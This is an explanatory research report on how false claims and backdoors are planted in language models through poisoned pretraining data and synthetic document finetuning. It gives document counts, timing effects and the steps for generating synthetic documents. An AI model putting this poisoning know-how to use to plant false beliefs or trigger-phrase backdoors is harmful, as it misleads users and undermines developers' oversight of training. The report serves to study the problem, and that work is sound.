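# Why it is easier to plant a claim about an obscure subject in a language model than to overturn a well-known fact

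## What does it mean for a model to believe a claim, and for a claim to be obscure?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of what they state about the world from the documents they are trained on. Some of those documents are wrong, and anyone who publishes on the web can add more. Suppose someone writes three hundred web pages for each of two false claims, stating each claim as fact, and a developer trains a model on all six hundred pages. One claim is that a local baker built the clock on the village hall in 1911, in a village of two hundred people that hardly anyone has written about. The other is that the capital of France is Lyon.

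Most people would expect the model to adopt the claim about the baker but not the one about Lyon. Its training data contains no other account of the clock, but it contains an enormous number of texts that treat Paris as the capital, many without saying so outright. That expectation is reasonable but imprecise. Researchers have several ways to check whether a model has adopted a claim, and the results can disagree. The clock also differs from the capital in more than one respect, so even if the model adopts only the claim about the baker, that result won't show which difference was responsible.

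### How a claim gets into a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

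In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives the opening of a passage and predicts the next token. An algorithm then shifts the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) very slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. This repeats across a very large body of text. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a passage is true, so a page that credits the baker and a page that credits a blacksmith both shift the same weights, in different directions.

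An attestation of a claim is a document, or a passage in one, that states or presupposes the claim. A guidebook that puts the French parliament "in the capital, on the left bank of the Seine" presupposes that Paris is the capital, so it is an attestation of that claim. A rival claim gives a different answer to the same question, such as that Lyon is the capital. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) reports that pretraining corpora of that period contained between 5 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. A 500-token page about the village would be one part in three billion of the largest corpus, and because developers avoid repeating text where they can, the page may appear only once in training.

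Finetuning is any shorter training that follows pretraining. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Researchers who study false claims often keep the next-word objective and change only the text. In continued pretraining, they train a finished model further on new documents. In synthetic document finetuning, the new documents are machine-written and all treat one chosen claim as true. The model in these experiments therefore sees the false documents last and close together, whereas an ordinary web author's pages would be scattered among all the other text in a future model's pretraining data.

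A claim can also reach a model with no training at all, through the text in its input: the user's question, the developer's instructions (the "system prompt"), or pages that a search engine fetches at the moment of answering, which is called retrieval. Inside the model, information flows from earlier tokens to later ones, so a sentence about the baker in the input can raise the probability of "baker" in the answer while the weights stay exactly as they were. The next conversation starts without it. (On a question with few credible documents, a data void, the search returns whatever there is.)

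One test of whether a model believes a claim in its prompt is whether it attributes the claim to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, place a false fact in a labelled field of the system prompt and try to get a model to treat it like something it learned in pretraining. They count an answer as a failure if it follows the false fact but cites the prompt as its source, as in "according to the information provided, a baker built it". By their standard, a model that answers this way is following the text without believing it.

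### How researchers measure belief

In this report, a model believes a claim if it has a stable tendency to assert, apply and defend it, whether or not it has any inner experience. Sutradhar and Roger also use "belief" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believed the claim.

Some critics argue that a language model cannot know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that what training rewards does not settle how a system works. Evolution rewarded humans for leaving descendants, and humans still track the truth on some matters as a by-product. This reply seems right, but it only leaves open the possibility that models have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein also propose conditions an internal state must meet to count as a belief, including that the model uses the state to produce its output.

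We can test whether the word "belief" is useful in practice. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They gave each model 16 different prompts about every case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single degree of belief for each case, then used that number to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models, it ranked the held-out answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The cases involved judgement under uncertainty rather than remembered facts, so the result applies only loosely to factual claims. Still, it is a reason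 for care with experiments on small models, whose answer to one form of a question may be a poor guide to their answer to another.

The most direct measure compares probabilities. Let *x* be the question, *a* the answer that the claim gives and *b* the answer of its rival. Then

log-odds = log p(*a* | *x*) − log p(*b* | *x*)

Zero means parity, and a positive value means that the model favours *a*. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, call this quantity the log-likelihood difference and define belief by it, as a preference between two competing answers; Paris against Marseille is one of their pairs. If an answer has several tokens, they add up the logarithms of each token's probability given the tokens before it. (Every further token can only lower that sum, so a fair pair has answers of similar length.)

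To illustrate the formula, suppose the model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and Lyon 0.001. Lyon's log-odds against Paris are then about −6.8, in natural logarithms. Suppose also that, for the builder of the clock, the model gives "a baker" 0.002 and "a blacksmith" 0.004. The baker's log-odds against the blacksmith are about −0.7. A claim's prior is its probability before the new documents arrive, so on these figures Lyon starts far behind Paris, while the baker is nearly level with the blacksmith. But log-odds only compare the two answers, so they are zero whether each has a probability of 0.45 or 0.002. The second case is the likely one for an obscure question, where the model has no answer rather than two strong candidates.

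Token probabilities also don't always match what a model writes. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) cautions that measures based on these probabilities capture only how probable tokens are in a given context. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, on multiple-choice questions, first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent the text answers of instruction-tuned models.

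Researchers also collect free-form answers and grade them, usually with a second language model as judge. Churina and colleagues sort theirs into correct, poisoned (matching the false answer) and ambiguous (matching neither). *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) excludes ambiguous answers and refusals. The unmodified model declined to answer about half of the open questions about events after the end of its training data. A score with these exclusions covers only the cases where the model gives a definite answer, which may be a minority on an obscure subject.

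A model can easily repeat a claim without believing it, so applying the claim unprompted is a stronger sign of belief. For example, Slocum and colleagues implant the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. They then ask the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment (hotter ovens wear out sooner). If the model had only memorised a sentence about cakes, we would not expect the 450°F figure to affect its maintenance estimate.

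The same researchers also test whether the belief holds up when challenged. They tell the model that it has just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, ask it to find the error in a text that contains the claim, and have another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts these tests, keeping an adversarial system prompt, self-critique and a multi-turn debate.

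The remaining measure is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence, to tell statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Researchers train the probe on ordinary facts and falsehoods, then apply it to the claim of interest. A probe may show when a model is playing a role and does not treat what it says as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The model took on the assigned identity in 98 per cent of test answers, but the probe scores for those figures' outdated beliefs rose by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is a typical falsehood and 1 a typical truth.

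When a probe classifies an obscure claim as true, such as the one about the baker, that is much weaker evidence of belief than the same result for a claim about Paris. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) points out that truth in natural text is mixed up with style, topic and frequency in the corpus. A probe may therefore have learned to recognise statements that many documents repeat, and claims about Paris are repeated far more often than claims about the village. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges more generally that probes may settle on features that merely correlate with truth. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a true/false probe also labels statements about entities absent from the training data as true or false, because it has no third option.

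Different tests of belief can give opposite results for the same model. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the cube law when solving physics problems, but when it was given a text that stated the law and asked what in the text was false, it correctly identified the law. It therefore believes the claim when tested by application but not under scrutiny. This may be partly because a request to find an error implies that there is one, while a physics problem does not. A report that a model believed a claim is incomplete unless it includes which test the model passed.

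### Three things that "obscure" can mean

The claim about the clock has three separate advantages over the claim about Lyon. Hardly any document mentions the village, no document names a different builder, and the claim fits everything else the model has learned, since village halls have clocks and tradesmen built things in 1911. The claim about Lyon has none of these advantages. France is among the most written-about subjects, the documents name Paris as its capital, and a capital at Lyon would conflict with what the model has learned about the president's residence, the parliament and the embassies.

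In everyday examples the three advantages tend to come together, and so one word covers them all. They can come apart in every combination.

| Claim | Subject rarely mentioned | No document contradicts it | Fits the rest of what the model has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A baker built the village clock in 1911 | yes | yes | yes |
| The capital of France is Lyon | no | no | no |
| The village, which its one gazetteer entry puts at 340 metres above sea level, lies at 12,000 metres | yes | no | no |
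| A coin dropped from the Eiffel Tower on a Tuesday falls upwards | no | yes | no |
| The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | no | no | yes |
| Stones float in the village pond | yes | yes | no |
| Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, for a model whose training data ends earlier | no | yes | yes |

The claims about Johnson and Indonesia are test cases from Slocum and colleagues. The claim about the pond is harder to classify. No page about the village discusses its stones, so nothing contradicts the claim directly, but the physics in any textbook rules it out. In the table, a document "contradicts" a claim only if it answers the same question about the same subject differently, and a conflict with a general law counts as poor fit. The distinction is not sharp, and it may well be less sharp inside a model, where knowledge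 of stones in general presumably affects any answer about these stones.

The rule examined here is that a model needs fewer documents to believe a new claim about an obscure subject than a claim that has to displace a well-known fact. Its predictions depend on which column of the table we use. If rival attestations are the obstacle to a new claim, the floating stones should be easy to plant and Johnson's refusal hard. If fit matters instead, the stones should be hard to plant and the refusal easy. If the amount of text on the subject matters, Indonesia's withdrawal should be hard to plant even though no document denies it.

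Experiments differ in which of these they vary, and their descriptions do not always make this clear. Slocum and colleagues sort false claims into four groups by plausibility, from events after the end of the training data to blatant falsehoods such as a cube law of gravity. Moving along that range first changes whether contradicting documents exist, then how badly the claim fits, but the subjects (Indonesia, Roman concrete, gravity) are never obscure. Churina and colleagues start from well-established facts and vary the proportion of false to true statements in the new training text, which directly varies the strength of the rival claim. An experiment that compares an invented person with a famous one usually changes all three at once, so any difference it finds could come from any of them.

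## How much text does a claim need with and without rivals?

Three hundred pages each for the baker and for Lyon may be plenty or far too few, depending on what else the training data contains and when it appears in training. A short, idealised calculation distinguishes these cases. It treats the model's answer to one question as a single adjustable number, counts every document equally, and ignores forgetting, limited storage and anything the model could infer from its other knowledge. None of these assumptions holds for real models, and the resulting errors matter most for the obscure claim.

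### Three idealised cases

Let *p* be the probability the model assigns to the new claim, and 1 − *p* the probability it assigns to the one rival. The log-odds are *z* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so *p* = σ(*z*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The training loss on each document is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that document's answer.

Suppose first that the model trains on old and new documents mixed together, as in ordinary pretraining. With *n* documents for the new claim and *N* for the old one, the total loss is

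L(*p*) = −*n* log *p* − *N* log(1 − *p*)

This is smallest where *n*/*p* = *N*/(1 − *p*), so that

*p* = *n*/(*n* + *N*)

The best prediction gives each claim a probability equal to its share of the relevant pages. If 50 pages support a claim about the baker and none support a rival claim, its probability is 50 out of 50, or 1. If 50 pages support Lyon and 10,000 support Paris, Lyon's probability is 50 out of 10,050, or about 0.5 per cent, and Lyon would need 10,000 pages to be as probable as Paris.

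Rival documents do much less harm if they disagree with each other. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) makes the point that when wrong answers can take many forms, a model that reproduces training frequencies divides their probability among those forms. If fifty pages credit the baker and fifty more each credit a different villager, the baker gets a probability of 0.5 and each of the others gets 0.01. He is fifty times as likely as any of them, even though half of the pages contradict the claim about him.

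Luck also matters more when documents are scarce. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) represents training as many separate coordinates, which are like separate questions. Each sample lands on one at random, and a fixed fraction of samples are false. If there are few samples per question, most questions never receive a false one and a small proportion receive one. If there are many, the share of false samples for each question is close to the overall fraction. The answer about the French capital is therefore predictable from the general quality of the web, while the answer about the clock depends on who happened to write about it.

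In the second case the model has finished its original training and now sees only the new documents. Each one shifts *z* in proportion to how improbable the model found it:

d*z*/d*t* = η·σ(−*z*)

Here *t* counts documents and η is the shift from one document when the model gives the new claim almost no probability. Since σ(−*z*) equals 1 − *p*, the shift is largest when the model is most confident of the old answer. A strong prior makes the distance longer but doesn't slow the movement. Integrating from a starting point *z*₀ below zero up to parity gives

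*t* = (1 + |*z*₀| − e^(−|*z*₀|))/η ≈ (1 + |*z*₀|)/η

The distance |*z*₀| is a logarithm, so it grows slowly with the number of old documents. The table assumes that the prior odds match the frequencies in the original training data.

| Prior odds against the new claim | Old attestation, relative to the first row | Exposure to reach parity, in units of 1/η | Exposure, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
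| 10:1 | 1 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 100:1 | 10 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000:1 | 100 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| 10,000:1 | 1,000 | 10.2 | 3.2 |

If η is 0.1, overcoming odds of 10:1 takes 32 documents and overcoming odds of 1,000:1 takes 79. When the old claim has a hundred times more support, displacing it therefore takes only 2.5 times as many documents, compared with a hundred times as many in the first case.

A model at parity does not yet believe the claim. By the same equation, moving from parity to odds of 10:1 in favour takes another 11.3 units, which is more than the entire move from 1,000:1 against to parity, because each document is now less surprising and so has less effect.

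This second case gives the obscure claim a smaller advantage than one might expect. The illustrative probabilities from before were 0.002 for the baker, 0.004 for the blacksmith, 0.001 for Lyon and 0.9 for Paris. The baker passes the blacksmith after about 1.2 units, and Lyon passes Paris after about 7.8. But if we treat all the other possible answers as a single rival, the baker starts at odds of about 500:1 against and needs 7.2 units to reach a probability of one half, compared with 7.9 for Lyon. So the baker can quickly become the most probable answer, because the other candidates are all weak, but a confident answer takes nearly as much text for him as for Lyon.

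The third case is a mixture. The developer trains the finished model on new documents but replays old ones alongside them, with the new ones making up a share ρ of all the documents that answer the question. New documents push *z* up and old ones push it down:

d*z*/d*t* = η[ρ·σ(−*z*) − (1 − ρ)·σ(*z*)] = η(ρ − *p*)

The movement stops when *p* = ρ. The prior affects how long this takes but not where the model settles. If one document in ten names Lyon, further training on that mixture will not take Lyon past 10 per cent. Churina and colleagues, who vary this share in their experiments, suggest that next-word training may amplify a repeated falsehood, much as repetition makes a statement seem truer to people. In that case a model could settle above ρ.

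Someone who writes web pages for a future model trained from scratch is in the first case. A researcher who finetunes a finished model on thousands of synthetic documents is in the second, or in the third if other text on the subject is mixed in. The small, logarithmic amount of text needed in the second case therefore doesn't apply to a web author.

### Does recall follow frequency?

Even when claims have no rivals, a model recalls a fact stated in five documents less reliably than one stated in five thousand. In the first case, the two should be recalled equally well, because *n*/(*n* + *N*) is 1 for any positive *n* when *N* is zero.

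Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, each in 12 languages. The model's training corpus, Dolma, is public, so they could count the documents in which each fact's subject and answer appear together. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of this count correlated with the probability of correct recall at *r* = 0.93. The relationship was weak after 41 billion tokens but already strong after 125 billion.

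They also looked for the number of documents that best separates recalled facts from the rest. In English it was 108, and this cut-off classified 82 per cent of facts correctly. I would not rely on it as a threshold for authors, because the model answers roughly 80 per cent of the English questions correctly anyway, so a rule that predicted success every time would do almost as well. The errors are more informative. The cut-off misclassified a little over 200 facts, and the model recalled only 7 of these, each from fewer than 108 documents. The other 200 or so appeared in at least 108 documents, but the model still got them wrong.

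The cut-off also varied between languages, from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic. Liu and colleagues trace many of the surprising successes to transfer from English. The model could answer a question about a fact that was rare in Catalan, for example, because the English version was common. This transfer was limited and mostly involved names, but it means the relevant *n* for a claim can include documents that share few words with the question.

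A correlation across different facts can mislead, because frequently stated facts also tend to concern famous things. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by asking OLMo models about the same fact in both directions, using relations such as being siblings or twin towns. The models more readily confirmed that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul than that Raul has a sibling named Diego. In general, they recognised a fact better when the frequent name came first, but the order made no significant difference when both names were frequent.

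The test counts "yes" answers to true statements, so a tendency to say yes about famous names might explain part of the pattern. If the pattern is real, a model might confirm that Lyon is twinned with the village but fail to confirm that the village is twinned with Lyon. Many subjects would have the same problem, since about two thirds of the English named entities counted by He and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 mentions in Dolma, and only about 5 per cent had more than 100,000.

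Results from continued pretraining most directly challenge the idea that it is easy to plant claims about obscure subjects. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that how often an entity appeared in pretraining was the strongest predictor of whether a model ever acquired updated knowledge about it. For frequent entities, recall rose during the first few passes over the documents and then fell again. Models learned little or nothing about rare entities, and no model acquired some of them at all. The paper attributes this to the model lacking a good enough internal representation of a rare entity to attach a new fact to.

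That finding covers only one of the three meanings of "obscure", the rarity of the subject. It suggests that rarity on its own is a handicap, and that the claim about the baker is easy to plant because it lacks rivals or is plausible. But rarity may not always be a handicap. Researchers at the University of Southern California inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into pretraining data and expected their models to memorise the popular ones better. Their 1-billion-parameter model showed no noticeable difference and their 8-billion-parameter model only a slight one. However, memorising a passage is a different task from attaching a fact to a name.

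### Why a claim without rivals still needs a minimum

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact. They mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people, with randomly drawn birthplaces, employers and other details, into ordinary educational web text. Nothing else in the training data mentioned these people, so the facts about them had no rivals. Each person's biography appeared between 1 and 256 times. The models, which were small at about 40 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20 per cent at about 10 exposures to 80 per cent at about 100.

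Those numbers come from tiny models trained on text that was 7 per cent biographies, so they can't be assumed to hold for a commercial system, but the shape of the curve is still instructive. Lu and Zhang describe it with a simple model in which each exposure to a fact adds a little progress towards learning it, and the language model can recall the fact only once the total passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the documents have changed the weights, but the language model still can't answer correctly.

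The threshold also depends on engineering choices that outside authors cannot see. In the same study, models trained with a 4-bit number format needed about 1.5 times as many exposures on web text to reach the same recall as models trained with a 16-bit one. Loss on held-out text, the usual measure of training quality, was only 2 per cent worse. Because that measure averages over all tokens, and rare facts make up very few of them, a developer could easily miss the effect on recall.

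The boundary looks blurrier in a larger corpus, where a model can learn some rare facts and forget some common ones. *LMEnt* (2025) tracks which facts a model learns and forgets over intervals of 20,000 training steps. The model learned about 8 per cent of the facts that appeared one to ten times in an interval, and forgot roughly 5 per cent of those that appeared more than a thousand times.

A claim also needs a minimum amount of text because models forget. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tracks individual documents, each seen once, through the training of OLMo 2 models. Before a document appears, the model treats it like any unseen text. When it appears, a memory signal spikes, and then most of it decays. This decay is not visible at the end of training, when early documents are about as detectable as late ones. That nearly led the researchers to conclude that the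 effect of a single reading lasts through 45 billion further tokens. But the late documents appeared when the learning rate was low, so they left a weaker signal despite being more recent. The final snapshot alone cannot separate the effect of recency from that of the learning rate.

We can add forgetting to the arithmetic. Let *w* be the strength of a memory, between 0 and 1. Exposures arrive at a rate *f*, each closing a fraction η of the remaining gap, and meanwhile the memory decays at a rate δ:

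d*w*/d*t* = η*f*(1 − *w*) − δ*w*

The memory settles at *w* = η*f*/(η*f* + δ). It is nearly complete if exposures are frequent enough that η*f* is much larger than δ, but stays close to zero if they are rare, however long training goes on. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) simulates a similar process with 10,000 separate memories, a few exposed very often and most seldom. Under steady decay, the frequently exposed memories survived and the rarely exposed ones faded, with a gradual transition between them.

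The rate *f* is the number of exposures per unit of training. If a developer spreads the same three hundred pages through five times as much text, *f* falls to a fifth of its value. The claim's share of the corpus can therefore matter even when no document disagrees with it.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this at a more realistic scale in *Hubble*. They inserted identical sets of texts, including invented biographies, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and randomised how often each text appeared, up to 256 times. Models with 8 billion parameters memorised the texts less well on nearly every task when trained on the larger corpus. The larger of the two model sizes tested needed fewer copies to memorise a text.

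Timing also mattered. 1-billion-parameter models given the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had lost them by the end. Models given the texts only in the last quarter retained more than models given them throughout training. The author of such texts can't control when a model is trained on them, since developers mostly shuffle their pretraining data.

The number of copies needed also depends on the test. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned measurably higher probability to Wikipedia passages after 4 copies, but Wei and colleagues saw no difference in verbatim reproduction until 16. With 16 copies of a biography, the model could fill in a missing detail almost perfectly when the prompt supplied most of the others, but it did much worse when given only the name. A user's question about who built the village clock is closer to the name-only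 prompt.

Limited storage can raise the minimum much further. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and varied their share. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25 per cent of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only when their share exceeded 30 per cent. Training for longer barely helped. At a share of 20 per cent, accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

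Their explanation is that a small model lacks the room to store everything, and storing a rare fact lowers the training loss less than storing a common pattern of English that takes up the same space. When the biographies make up less than a critical share of the corpus, the model doesn't store them. This differs from the competition between Lyon and Paris because every other document in the corpus competes for space, whatever its subject. The critical share falls roughly as a power of model size, so large models have more room for facts about village clocks. These experiments also required models to learn hundreds of thousands of facts at once. A single claim about one clock needs very little space, though storing it also lowers the loss very little.

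### Is a trigger phrase an unoccupied subject?

This makes the best-known result on small numbers of documents look surprising. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain phrase is in the input. In this case the behaviour was producing gibberish. They pretrained models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text suited to its size, so the largest model saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

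A trigger phrase can be read as an extreme case of an obscure subject. It appears in no other document, so *N* is zero, and it doesn't matter whether there are 10,000 or 10 billion documents about other things. On this reading, a claim without rivals depends on the number of documents that make it, not their share of the training data. The failure with 100 documents also fits, since it looks like the minimum seen with rare facts.

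Comparisons that hold model size fixed give this reading some support. Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the backdoor was about equally effective. In finetuning, they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples and again found that the number of planted samples mattered far more than their share of the data. A phrase followed by gibberish is like the claim that stones float in the village pond, in that its subject is rare and no document contradicts it. Models learned it even though it fits badly with everything else they have learned about how text continues.

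But the invented biographies in Hubble also had no rivals, and their share of the training data did matter. Part of the difference may come from model size. In the main comparison by Souly and colleagues, the models grew along with the corpus. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so their size could partly offset any harm from dilution. Given the runs at fixed model size, this can't fully explain the difference. I suspect the more important difference is how much there is to learn. The 250 documents all teach one crude rule, whereas each invented biography in Hubble contains nine separate details, any of which the model may fail to retain.

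The backdoors also faded slowly. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, in one test the planted behaviour declined only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps grew. A memory that fades this gradually can survive long gaps between exposures, so the spacing of the documents makes little difference. The results with biographies suggest that a claim about a clock may fade faster.

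Even for planted behaviours, the number of examples needed is not always constant. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a finetuning case in which the outcome depended on the percentage of planted samples rather than their absolute number. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), adding clean examples that contrasted with the planted ones strengthened a planted trait, although a minimum number of planted examples was still necessary.

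The trigger-phrase result supports a narrow version of the reading, that a few hundred documents in a very large corpus can be enough to teach a model a simple association when nothing competes with it. It does not establish that 250 web pages would make a model believe in the baker. Souly and colleagues measured whether the model's output turned into gibberish, which a model can't apply to a new problem or defend in an argument. They describe their backdoors as a narrow subset of possible behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more data. They also did not show that these backdoors survive finetuning into an assistant.

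The closest pretraining experiment on claims that do have rivals is older. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them planted. One set of models received text that favoured one side in each of 100 comparisons. Fifty were between products, such as two makes of car. The other fifty had a correct answer, and the planted text always supported a wrong one, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. After further training as assistants, these models favoured the planted answers on both kinds of question more than models that had seen no planted text. In one example, the output of a 7-billion-parameter model put Texas as slightly smaller than California and included invented areas for both that fitted the claim.

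The frequency formula uses the share of documents that answer the same question, whereas the 0.1 per cent here is a share of all text, so the formula doesn't imply that the planted text should have had almost no effect. That share amounts to 100 million tokens, or about a million for each comparison if the text was spread evenly. Few ordinary web pages compare Mont Blanc with Everest directly, so the planted text may well have been in the majority on that exact question. But a great many pages describe Everest as the highest mountain in the world, and each of them supports the true answer. Zhang and colleagues did not count either kind of page, so we can't work out what the formula would have predicted.

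Their test was also easy to pass, since the model only had to give the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative on new wordings of the question. They did not test whether it applied the false claim elsewhere or held on to it when challenged. They made these comparisons at only one share of planted text, and tried smaller shares, down to one token in a million, only for a gibberish trigger like the one Souly and colleagues later used. The model's response to that trigger survived assistant training when the planted text was 0.001 per cent of the corpus, but they did not measure the minimum for a false claim about Everest.

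## Does a false claim's prior plausibility predict whether it can be implanted?

Zhang and colleagues used the same amount of text to plant each false claim and gave the claims one easy test, so their results can't show whether an absurd claim needs more text than a believable one. Two related studies used synthetic document finetuning to vary the claim while holding the number of documents fixed. Both found that less plausible claims are harder to implant, though how much harder depends a great deal on the test. Neither study establishes whether the difficulty comes from documents that contradict the claim or from the claim's poor fit with the model's other knowledge.

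### Writing a world in which the claim is true

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, introduced the version of the technique that aims to change a model's beliefs, and took most of the procedure from earlier safety experiments. The procedure begins with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. One such text, from Slocum and colleagues, supports the claim that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match Fibonacci ratios. It describes a researcher who discovered the effect in 2018, brain scans that explain it, an analysis of 14 million trades and a hedge fund that improved its forecasts.

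The detail in the universe context also covers consequences that the claim alone leaves open. For a claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, for example, it can specify whether the length of the year changes or some other mechanism keeps it the same.

A language model lists the key facts in this text. For each fact, it proposes types of document that might mention it, such as news articles and textbooks, then comes up with specific ideas for each type and writes the full documents. Finally, it criticises and rewrites every document, removing contradictions and leftover placeholders.

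Slocum and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents for each claim, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a fixed marker at the start of each synthetic document, which the model read but did not learn to predict. This let the model learn the documents' content while associating the production of such documents with the marker. Without the web pages and the marker, the trained model brought up the claim far too often. One model, trained on a false account of how the ALS drug Relyvrio won approval, mentioned the drug in an answer about careers in healthcare policy.

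They then trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the next word in the mixture, one claim at a time. The web pages were a general sample, so few of them can have been about the claim. The experiment is therefore close to the second idealised case, in which the model trains only on new documents.

It probably matters little that the documents are synthetic. Wang and colleagues compared synthetic documents with real news articles about true events after the end of a model's training data, using the same number of tokens, and the model learned about equally well from both. The training method may matter more. Slocum and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, whereas Wang and colleagues also tried adjusting every weight in Llama, which implanted the most absurd claims more firmly. Some of the difficulty of implanting absurd claims in these experiments could come from adjusting only the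 added weights.

### Which claims take hold?

Wang and colleagues chose twelve false claims, four in each of three classes. The first class was about events after the model's training data ended. One such claim was that Brian Thompson, the American insurance executive whom a gunman killed in December 2024, had survived. The second class was about earlier events and was conceivable, such as the claim that twelve nations bid for the 2034 football World Cup (Saudi Arabia was the only bidder). The third class was egregiously false, such as the claim that arithmetic gives different results in different places.

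Researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, on 40,000 documents per claim. On multiple-choice and open questions, the trained model mostly answered in line with the false claims in all three plausibility classes. The hardest test presented the true and false accounts in full and asked the model to reason about which was more likely. Scores on that test fell with each step down in plausibility. On gravity, Haiku used the false cube law to solve a physics problem but rejected it when shown both accounts. The Llama model also used the cube law and then identified it as an error, so the pattern is not limited to one developer's models.

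Slocum and colleagues doubled the number of claims to 24 and added a class of subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. In practical tasks, the trained models often applied the false claims from every class except the egregious one. Some claims also affected answers on subjects far from those in the original documents. The model trained on the Fibonacci claim recommended that a university teach psychology to its finance students, and cited the invented research as support. Training on the cube law changed estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

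A trained model's use of a false claim doesn't tell us much by itself, because a model that had the claim only in its system prompt did much the same. The two models differed when the researchers challenged them. One false claim was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, by 52 per cent to 48, when in fact they had rejected it. When told that it had just been finetuned on something false, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, "according to verified information", while the prompted model gave the true result. The researchers also attributed the false answer to a different model and asked what was wrong with it. The trained model disputed when a six-week abortion ban had come into force, but still accepted the false vote result.

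Across the 24 claims, trained models generally maintained the conceivable and subtle ones through these challenges and four turns of debate. They often failed to find the error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The egregious claims were less stable, and neither training nor prompting produced much belief in them when the researchers supplied both full accounts.

The trained model might only be playing along with its documents. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that each claim was true. This model scored well on open and multiple-choice questions but did poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. They then wrote scenarios in which the false answer would harm someone. For the subtle errors and conceivable past events, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the trained one, which is decent evidence that the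 trained model was not pretending about those two classes of claim. The researchers do not report the same gap for egregious claims, so pretence is harder to rule out there.

Success in implanting false claims about events after the end of the training data is less impressive than it looks. Slocum and colleagues started from newsworthy true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which the events did not happen. Because the true events were surprising, the unmodified model often assigned the false version a higher probability, so training had only to reinforce it. A claim about the village clock would not start with this advantage, although the training data would also contain no competing claim.

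Letting a model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently reduce its belief in the false claims. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, after training it on six false claims, two from each class except events after the training data. The model switched between the true and false versions of a claim while reasoning at most about a tenth of the time. These switches tended to be towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

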